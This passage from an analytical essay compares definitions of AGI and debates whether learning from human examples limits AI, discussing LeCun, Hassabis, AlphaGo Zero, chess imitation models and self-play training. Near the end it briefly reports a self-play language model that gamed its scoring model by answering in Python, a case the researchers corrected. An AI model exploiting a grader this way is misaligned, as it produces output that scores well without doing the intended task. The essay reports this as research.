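Hendrycks and colleagues also come close to requiring human likeness. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they distrust workarounds. For instance, they call it a "contortion" when a language model makes up for missing long-term memory by keeping a great deal of text in its context window. They object that this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks. If so, a test that included work of that length would expose the failure without any theory of human memory. If the workaround succeeded, it is hard to see why the system should be marked down for lacking a separate long-term memory.

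### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) disagree on this point in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They note that the division between short-term and long-term memory describes human brains and may not apply to AI, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Their framework comes from Google DeepMind. Its authors include Morris and Shane Legg, and Legg had once tried to define intelligence without reference to people.

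Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give the system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same unpublished tasks for each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it.

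This fixes a weakness in earlier work, which Burnell and colleagues criticise for lacking robust comparisons with people. The 57% score that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of adults. But the 2026 paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and it reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It also only hypothesises that a weak faculty leads to failure at real tasks.

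"Human-level" would mean different things under these definitions. Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with people who finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues give a full score only to a system that has mastered every area they test, which is more than a college degree implies.

### The one working example

Hendrycks and colleagues justify their approach by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". This is probably the strongest practical reason for a human target. Because the human brain has this breadth of ability, developers who aim for it know that a physical system can achieve it. By contrast, AIXI, the best agent by Legg and Hutter's measure, can't run on any computer. Researchers also have a century of human test results to draw on, and when a machine fails at something most adults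 find easy, its developers learn where to look for a fault.

The existence of the brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that it is the limit or that a machine has to reach it the same way, just as seagulls didn't show that aircraft had to flap their wings. People also may not be the only example of intelligence. Chollet observes that companies, markets and biological evolution fit common definitions of intelligence, since they achieve goals and adapt across many conditions, and that we refuse to call them intelligent because they aren't enough like us. If he is right, people look like the only example partly because we were already using ourselves as the standard.

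Each of these definitions also reflects the limits of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out even some human senses, such as smell and touch, and include none that people lack. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with lidar (measuring distance by laser) and generating images directly, and say that future versions of their list will have to include these. Their current version does include reading text directly, without seeing or touching it, which no person can do, but they set the minimum at understanding a text as well as a person reading it.

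Developers built lidar perception and image generation even though human definitions of intelligence leave them out. Such omissions evidently don't stop people from building an ability they have a use for. The definitions might still hold back abilities that nobody has thought to want, but evidence about those is hard to find.

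## The case that human intelligence is too narrow a target

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, thinks human definitions have a bigger problem than leaving out abilities such as lidar. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his colleagues disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In February 2026, LeCun, Goldfeder and two co-authors built on this objection, arguing that AGI is a confused goal and that researchers should replace it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

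### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, handle objects and reason about abstract things. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can train for almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reply with the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who is as well adapted to chess as any human has ever been but still plays far worse than computers. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, and that people in general are bad at it.

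They argue that we don't notice how narrow our intelligence is because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and we mistake those abilities for the full range of possible ones. They cite Moravec's paradox, which is that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people.

The Carlsen example shows that the best human performance can be far from the best possible, which is a good reason not to put a champion at the top of a scale. It is weaker evidence about generality, which concerns how many things a person can learn, not how well a machine does them. Carlsen learned chess even though evolution had no reason to prepare him for it. Chollet's longest-route puzzle is better evidence of a blind spot, because people do badly at it even by modest standards.

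### General or universal

LeCun had made a similar case on a podcast in December 2025, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

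Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. He used "generality" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines (a Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program). As for Carlsen, Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

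Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, a person has finite memory, time and attention, and so can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They therefore deny that people are general in Hassabis's sense or universal in Legg and Hutter's.

People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. A picture made of just 300 black or white pixels can take more forms than there are atoms in the observable universe. Every way of dividing those pictures into two groups is a possible task, and almost all of the divisions follow no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising an answer for nearly every picture. No computer could do that either, so the tiny fraction isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to people. Hardly anyone would want a machine that could do the tasks people can't learn for this reason.

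Much of the dispute is about what "general" means. Both sides accept that people have limited resources, that evolution shaped what we find easy, and that computers play chess better than people do. Hassabis uses "general" for what a type of system could learn without practical limits, while LeCun uses it for what a system can do within them. Neither usage works well as a definition of AGI. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. If "general" means able to handle nearly every possible problem, no finite system will qualify.

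*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a reply to LeCun, takes a middle position. It defines universality as competence at all tasks, which no limited agent can have, and generality as the capacity to become competent in new areas by learning. It argues that people have this capacity, partly because they can move their reasoning into proofs, symbols and tools.

This raises the factual question of how far people can get beyond their evolved abilities with such help. Carlsen's case looks different if tools count. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that writing a program that plays much better than he does is "not particularly difficult", but it is people who write such programs. Likewise, people can't echolocate like bats, but they built sonar. Whether the person or the tool gets the credit is again partly a matter of definition, but it makes a practical difference when someone has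 to decide whether the people in a comparison may use a computer.

LeCun and Hassabis may also agree more about current technology than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that both said at Davos in January that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

### Three requirements for a target

Goldfeder and colleagues set three requirements for a useful target. It must be feasible, at least in theory. It must be consistent, so a definition that claims generality must be general. It must also be assessable, which means researchers can measure progress towards it and derive smaller goals from it.

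They sort definitions along two axes. The axis they call capability separates definitions on which a system must be able to do tasks straight away from those on which it must be able to learn them. The other axis is scope, which runs from anything at all to only the important things that humans can do. They then reject the main definitions one by one:

| Definition | Fault according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
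|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible, because it asks a system to perform all of these tasks and not to adapt to them |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Not consistent, because he admits that people are general only in a limited sense |
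| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because human cognition isn't general |
| Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent, because it covers only humans and only cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent, because it covers only some tasks, and not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

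OpenAI's definition appears twice in the paper's table, once credited to Morris and colleagues, with a different fault listed each time. The paper does state that some definitions fail for several reasons.

Together, the requirements of feasibility and consistency rule out any definition of AGI. A definition that covers everything is infeasible, and one that covers less is inconsistent because it calls something general that isn't. A definition can meet both requirements only by avoiding the word "general", as SAI does. Hendrycks and colleagues could make theirs consistent by calling their target "human-range AI", without changing any of the questions in their test.

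Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection. They answer that wording matters when it describes a whole field's goal, because the belief that people are general has led researchers to define AGI as mimicking humans. That could be true, but their evidence is other definitions, and they don't cite a project that aimed lower because of one.

They also dismiss Legg and Hutter too quickly. Legg and Hutter proposed a scale and did not require any system to reach the top of it. A scale can be useful even if nothing can reach one end, as with temperature, which physicists measure from absolute zero.

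### No free lunch with three mushrooms

Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that true generality is infeasible. David Wolpert proved these theorems in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Roughly, they mean that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

For example, a learner is told whether the first two of three mushrooms are safe or poisonous and has to predict the third. The table compares two methods. "Same" predicts that the third mushroom will be like the second, and "opposite" predicts that it won't.

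| First | Second | Third (unseen) | "Same" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

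Both methods are right four times out of eight, and no other method can do better, even with more computing power. Whatever the learner finds out about the first two mushrooms, two possibilities remain, and any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

The result depends on treating all eight rows as equally likely. Suppose instead that mushrooms growing together usually belong to the same species, so that "all safe" and "all poisonous" each have probability 1/4, and the other six rows have 1/12 each. "Same" is then right two-thirds of the time and "opposite" one-third.

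Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply on a larger scale in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If all sets of labels are equally likely, almost all of them are noise with nothing to learn. At most about one random string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data sets are far more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels in real tables and images, and could then compress most of those labels well below the length that random ones would need.

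They also tested whether a learner designed for one field could work in another. They took tables of data on topics such as online clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on the results. The networks performed well, even though they were designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and these pixels were not. In another experiment, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex. Even untrained language models with random settings favoured simple sequences.

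Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share a lot of simple structure, that neural networks already favour such structure, and that one learner can therefore handle many kinds of problem. They write that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how much to build into a model. Their argument seems to answer the objection to broad learners based on the theorems. It doesn't show that a broad learner will beat a specialist, because an image network can predict airline delays well without being the best model for that task.

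Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, think that the theorem also applies to predicting the next problem from earlier ones, because that is itself a learning problem. The simple structure of earlier problems is therefore not enough reason to expect simple structure in the next one. The paper illustrates this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes some function and survives the day only if it gives the correct output for that day's input. If the original population contains all possible functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. They do better only if the population favoured certain functions from the start.

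Every learner therefore needs some assumption that it didn't get from data. This applies equally to specialists and generalists, so it favours neither. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest favouring programs that are short given the information already available, and they prove that a rival can out-predict an ideal learner of this kind only to the extent that the rival's code contains additional information about the data. This partly supports specialisation, because a specialist may well have such information built in. The ideal learner is also impossible to run, so real generalists can fall short of it for other reasons.

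Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They present this as a restatement of the same point, but the theorem doesn't involve energy. The energy version also assumes that every task needs its own share, whereas a child who learns to add can use one method for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

### Proteins and laundry

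Even if broad learners are feasible, specialists might still be better. Goldfeder and colleagues draw on biology, where an organism that can live in many environments is rarely ideal for any of them, and on economics, where competition eliminates firms that fall short in their market. Training a machine learning system on several tasks can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can do harm if they compete for the system's capacity, a problem known as negative transfer.

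Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its accuracy improved dramatically with training and a design intended for that one problem. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either task.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that a system can be very useful without being broad. It is much weaker evidence that specialised systems outperform general ones, because the programs it overtook were also specialised in protein structure. To support their claim, Goldfeder and colleagues would need to compare AlphaFold with a general model built from similar data and computing power, which they don't do.

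There is some evidence on the other side. Goldblum and colleagues describe how tasks that once had their own specialised methods now share one architecture, the transformer, which also underlies today's language models. GPT-5 also outscored GPT-4 in mathematics and in reading and writing on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, considers current models strong at both code and mathematics. George (2026) argues in *The Scarcity Theory of Specialization* that people specialise because their memory and time are limited, and that large AI models can gain breadth and depth together because they escape those limits.

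These cases show that a system can get better at several things at once, but not that it would match AlphaFold. Code and mathematics also probably have more in common than proteins and laundry.

The analogies with organisms and firms have drawn criticism too. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an older essay, argues that trade-offs in evolved brains need not limit artificial ones. Natnael Getahun made a similar point in a March 2026 blog reply to Goldfeder and colleagues. An organism can't easily change its environment, he wrote, but developers can change an AI system's architecture or the computing power it needs. He would rather reduce negative transfer than give up on general systems, and he asks what would be wrong with using one AI for proteins and laundry if it were cheap and very good at both. I see nothing in Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that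 would make this wrong, though developers also have limited computing power.

Goldfeder and colleagues must also address the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. They accept it, but distinguish knowing about a subject from concentrating on it. They argue that future developers may need to know less about proteins, but their systems will still benefit from working on proteins alone. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by training two otherwise similar systems, one on proteins alone and one on proteins and much else.

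Such a test might not settle the matter, because they allow an exception. A broad system could match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different queries to different parts of the model, as some large language models do. If that counts as specialisation, a general model that beat AlphaFold could also be evidence for their view. The exception makes their claim about how capable systems work harder to refute, but it weakens their advice to build separate systems.

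Other advocates of specialists mean different things by the word. Wasi (2026), in *Position: Biomedical NLP Demands Specialization, Not Generalization*, argues for language models specialised in biomedicine. *Position: Assistive AI requires Personalized Specialists, not Generalists* defines a specialist by how closely it is tied to one user and that user's surroundings, so such an assistant could be very broad.

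### What SAI leaves undefined

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. Much of this definition still refers to people. The full range of human tasks is the minimum, and a system must be able to outperform people on each one, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

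They think this is feasible because an SAI only has to be able to learn all of these tasks, not master them all at once. But a single system that could learn any human task would still be general in the sense that LeCun's critics use, although its generality would lie in what it can learn rather than what it can already do.

The proposal may not describe a single system. Eric Siegel, a former Columbia professor who advises companies on machine learning, reads it as a return to narrow AI that tackles one task at a time. The paper partly supports this reading, since it recommends a diversity of models and expresses doubt that any single system will adapt as people do. If Siegel is right, it isn't clear whose speed of adaptation to measure, because the engineers who build each specialized system would do some of the adapting. In Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman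 Adaptable Intelligence*, Siegel welcomes the emphasis on adaptability but worries that the words "superhuman" and "intelligence" will add to the hype that the proposal is meant to counter. He also notes that LeCun's new company has just raised $1 billion.

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the word "utility" to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, but they admit that they haven't defined it precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates, and leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. However, their requirement that a target be assessable depends on this choice, because nobody can test a system on useful tasks without deciding which tasks those are. If people decide by what is useful to them, SAI has a human frame of reference too, although a wider one than a list of human abilities. If they decide by economic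 value, SAI uses the same criterion as OpenAI's definition.

Speed of adaptation also needs a more precise definition, because it could mean how little time a system needs or how little experience. Suppose two robots learn to sort recycling as well as an experienced worker. One takes an hour and makes ten million attempts in simulation. The other takes a day but makes only fifty attempts, all with real rubbish.

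*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out another weakness of definitions based on learning. A system might satisfy them by merely simulating learning after sufficiently broad training. Chollet's formula guards against this by penalising prior knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency and realistic resource limits, but give no formula and no rule for trading one resource against another.

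SAI's definition would also have to specify which tasks count and how much. Averaged over every possible task, no system learns faster than any other, a result known as No Free Lunch. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of generality is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. He objects to "human-level" because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and to "can learn anything" because of No Free Lunch. SAI avoids the second objection only by limiting itself to human and useful tasks, so it depends heavily on a list of tasks that it leaves unspecified.

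Goldfeder and colleagues also use SAI to argue for particular research methods. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions. They criticise language models that produce text one piece at a time, because errors build up. If each step had a 1% chance of an error, about 37% of 100-step answers would be free of errors, and fewer than one in 20,000 answers of 1,000 steps. But that calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. The preference for these methods also doesn't follow from the definition of SAI. If a language model learned new tasks fastest, it would score highest on SAI's measure, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that SAI doesn't dictate an architecture.

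Their proposal is very close to Chollet's measure, as they acknowledge. He also treats people as specialised and measures learning rather than skill. They name two differences: they won't call such intelligence general, and they reject his view that researchers should benchmark progress against human intelligence. Avoiding the word "general" doesn't change what anyone would measure. The second difference could matter more, though Chollet's formula doesn't depend on a human benchmark.

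Their more distinctive claim is that, in practice, too much attention to human-level scores can lead developers to aim at the wrong thing. They point out that systems can surpass people without imitating them, for example through self-play. Experiments can test whether imitation holds a system back.

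## Whether learning from human examples sets a ceiling

A system that learns by copying people seems unable to surpass them. In the best-known test of this idea, DeepMind built a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games, and then another that learned from the rules alone.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo used one kind of neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). It learned first by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs and then by playing against itself, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. So a program that started by copying amateurs was able to beat one of the best professionals, though it had also learned from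 self-play.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left out the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and improved by repeating three steps:

1. The program played against itself. Before each move it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by a network that gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win.
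2. Training adjusted the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, which were usually much stronger than the network's own suggestions. It also adjusted the estimates towards the actual result.
3. If the new network beat the best earlier one in more than 55% of 400 test games, it became the player for the next round.

AlphaGo Zero was therefore an imitator too, but it imitated its own search, which kept getting better as the network did.

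AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million practice games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A player with a 200-point lead would be expected to win about 75% of games.

These results don't isolate the effect of the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same set of games, one improvement added over 600 points and another added about 600 more. Those gains come from a separate test, so they can't simply be subtracted from AlphaGo Zero's lead, but they suggest that much of the lead came from the network design.

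In a fairer comparison, both programs used the new design. The researchers trained a second network to predict moves in human games, mostly played by amateurs, and gave it the same kind of search. This network predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network, and the program using it also played better at the start. But AlphaGo Zero overtook that program within the first 24 hours of training and finished much stronger.

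The better predictor of human moves was therefore the weaker player. This makes sense because training a network to imitate professionals rewards it for predicting their mistakes and penalizes it for choosing better moves. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It also discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known.

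According to Scientific American, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote at the time that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The paper claims only that human data "may impose a ceiling". The comparison supports this weaker claim for one kind of training, in which a network learns only by copying human moves.

### How a copy can beat its teachers

Even pure imitation can sometimes produce a system that is better than everyone it learned from. Suppose many players have faced the same position, and only one move is right. With invented numbers, their records might look like either of these:

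| Players' moves | A model that copies their frequencies | A model that always takes the commonest move |
|---|---|---|
| 40% right, 12% on each of five wrong moves | right 40% of the time | always right |
| 40% right, 60% on the same wrong move | right 40% of the time | always wrong |

Taking the commonest move removes mistakes that differ from player to player. It makes a shared mistake permanent.

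Developers can lower a setting called temperature to make a model favour the most common option instead of copying how often each option appears. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it has learned. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which raises the probability of the right move in the top row from 40% to about 69%. At 0.25, that probability rises to about 96%, and near zero the model almost always picks the most probable option.

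*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can outperform the best expert it learns from. The paper assumes an ideal imitator that learns from several experts, each of whom contributes equally in every situation. If the imitator makes each choice exactly as often as the experts do collectively, its average score equals the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best expert. Sampling at a low temperature, which favors the most common choices, removes this ceiling if those choices are better overall than any single expert's.

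Experts with different strengths can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose one player is perfect in the opening and picks moves at random in the endgame, while another does the reverse, and every position offers ten moves, only one of them right. Over an equal mix of positions, each player is right 55% of the time. In any given position, their combined records contain the right move 55% of the time and each wrong move only 5% of the time. A model that always picks the most common move in those records is therefore right every time.

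### Chess players rated 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea using a database of about a billion chess games from Lichess, a free online server. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to continue the written record of a game. The training data included the moves and the result, but not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels.

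At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500. The first was about 450 points stronger than the best player in its training data. At a temperature of 1, neither model played better than the players it was trained on, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and found that the lower temperature raised that chance by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in some positions. This fits how weak players can play sensibly for a long time and then lose with one blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually not a blunder.

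The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found that the stronger players' moves were less varied. However, they could measure this only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and three models are few to base an explanation on. The mistakes left at 1500 are plausibly ones that many players share.

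Training on human games therefore produced much stronger play than that of the humans who played them, but still at a modest level. Stockfish's own estimates implied that the model trained on players rated up to 1000 would still lose more games than it won against level 1, the easiest level in the test. Zhang and colleagues also say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. They found that lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but they compared the models with the same models at higher temperatures, not with the people who wrote the training text.

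### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Language models learn from far more varied material than chess records, and predicting that material can require abilities that none of its writers had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made this argument about prediction in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A person making up a string of nonsense words can write anything, but predicting the next word, even with a 20% chance of being right, would require knowing a great deal about that person.

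*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also mentions lists on the internet that give the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that processes the text from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to find its factors, which is much harder when the primes have hundreds of digits.

Predicting human text can reward abilities beyond human level, because a perfect predictor would have to be superhuman in many ways. But training may never produce an ability that the task rewards. For example, no amount of training on text guarantees that a model will learn to factor enormous numbers.

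Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply that such a model could become much smarter than a person in the limit. He asked whether its most useful thinking would serve to predict what a person would say, or would come about through that prediction. If a user asks for a diagnosis, a model that only predicts what a particular doctor will write, even extremely well, will still give that doctor's probable answer, including probable mistakes. Getting better answers may require a different kind of training.

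### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, think AI systems should be trained through experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people hasn't by itself produced superhuman intelligence across many important subjects and probably can't. Their main reasons are that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from that data.

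In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that systems should generate their own data by acting and observing what happens, because this data can get harder and more informative as the system improves. Such a system would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a material. They believe that rewards based on experts' opinions also create a ceiling, because the experts may not recognise a better idea.

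To show why observation matters, Silver and Sutton imagine training a system on human thought from earlier periods. A system that learned physics from the writings of 1,000 years ago might have explained events in religious terms, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think a system restricted to existing text would become an echo chamber. The example is persuasive for physics, where new facts come from the world. It applies less directly to mathematics, where someone can prove a new theorem without new observations, although a system still needs a way to check its proof.

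Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, written so that a computer can check each line. It then generated about 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a checker test the results, and it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof shows how far a system can go beyond its human examples, though it did start with them.

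In places, Silver and Sutton make the stronger claim that systems trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", even though many of these systems also use reinforcement learning. "Existing human knowledge" could mean what any one person knows or what all people know between them, which would be a far higher ceiling. The chess models passed every individual player they learned from, perhaps using only moves that at least one of those players would have considered. If a language model could similarly combine what a chemist and a statistician know, it might solve problems that neither could, and much useful work may be of this kind.

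The essay also explains why developers turned to human data. Systems trained with reinforcement learning had mastered Go, chess and many video games, all of which have a simulator and a clear reward. According to Silver and Sutton, the method didn't extend from such closed problems to the open-ended ones of ordinary life, while training on human text gave language models a much wider range of abilities. AlphaGo Zero needed perfect knowledge of the rules and an unambiguous winner, and a science or health assistant has neither. Silver and Sutton expect systems that act on computers and in laboratories to close this gap, but they only sketch how this might work and report no experiment.

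Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn without human data. *Era of Experience*, a March 2026 blog post, mentions reports of a seed round of around one billion dollars, which would be the largest raised by a European start-up. The money shows that investors take the idea seriously, but evidence that it works would be a system that learned something as open-ended as chemistry or conversation without human examples.

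### Reinforcement learning after human text

Most developers combine the two approaches by training a model on human text and then rewarding it for good results. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, tested a fairly pure version of this in early 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. It took a model already trained on a huge amount of text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without giving it human demonstrations of reasoning to copy. The model's score on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad rose from about 16% to over 70%. In a passage that Silver and Sutton quote, DeepSeek wrote that "we simply provide it with the right incentives" and that the model developed its problem-solving strategies by itself.

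Yue and colleagues questioned this interpretation later in 2025. They compared models before and after such training, giving each model many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often did better when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of, but had not taught them new kinds.

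An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easier problem | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, harder problem | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | over 99% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as likely to succeed on the first attempt. But training has narrowed it to methods that work for the easier problem, and it no longer uses the unusual approach that occasionally solved the harder one.

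If this is typical, a model's human training data would continue to limit it after reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that R1-Zero's training method has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer by how far its score exceeds the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that question. It can learn only from problems it already solves sometimes, and at the start of training, its pretraining determines which problems those are.

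That limit may not be permanent, because solving moderately hard problems may bring harder ones within reach. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that after much longer training, models solved some problems that the original models couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The two findings are compatible if short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and longer training on suitable problems adds new ones.

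The test that Yue and colleagues used also becomes less meaningful as the number of attempts grows. A random player could in principle play any game that AlphaGo Zero later played, but the chance of it making even ten particular moves in a row on an empty Go board is less than one in 10²⁵, so nobody would claim that AlphaGo Zero had its ability at the start. Whether a language model "already had" an ability likewise depends on how many attempts one counts as reasonable. If the original model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a proof checker may make it practical to find the right one, but a user with a medical question would have no way to choose among the 256 answers.

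Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) also tried to train a model without prepared problems. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, a small language model from Meta acted as both a challenger, which wrote instructions, and a solver, which tried to carry them out. A separate model scored the answers, and the challenger received a higher reward when the solver did badly. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Compared with itself, the original model wins a third of the time, and the rest are ties or losses. After self-play, the model won 40.6% of the time, against 40.9% for a version trained on an existing set of instructions.

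So the self-play model improved about as much as it would have with the prepared instructions. But it had already learned language from human text, and it needed the other model's scores. In some experiments, the solver began answering most questions in the programming language Python because the scoring model happened to give those answers higher scores. Kuba and colleagues prevented this by adding a score for the quality of the exchange. AlphaGo Zero could not have had this problem, because the rules of Go determine who wins.

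Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that most research on self-play in language models concerns subjects where a program can check the answers. They also describe two models that learned from their own unchecked answers. The models' average scores on mathematics tests rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, but further rounds helped little or lowered the scores. They attribute this to errors in the models' answers, which build up from one round to the next.

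Human examples can also widen the range of a system's practice. Yu and colleagues asked several models to invent 1,000 questions each without any examples, then scored each set by how many distinct kinds of question it contained. The two most varied sets scored 12.0 and 11.1, and each model's questions reflected its earlier training. When the researchers prompted with examples drawn from across a pool of 175 instructions, the score rose to 29.1, higher than the pool's own 20.0, though more varied questions aren't necessarily better.

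### Whether a human start leaves a mark

The Go program AlphaGo Master provides the most direct evidence about systems that start with human data and then learn by themselves. It had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. In January 2017 it beat the strongest human professionals online by 60 games to 0, so starting from human examples had clearly not limited it to a human level.

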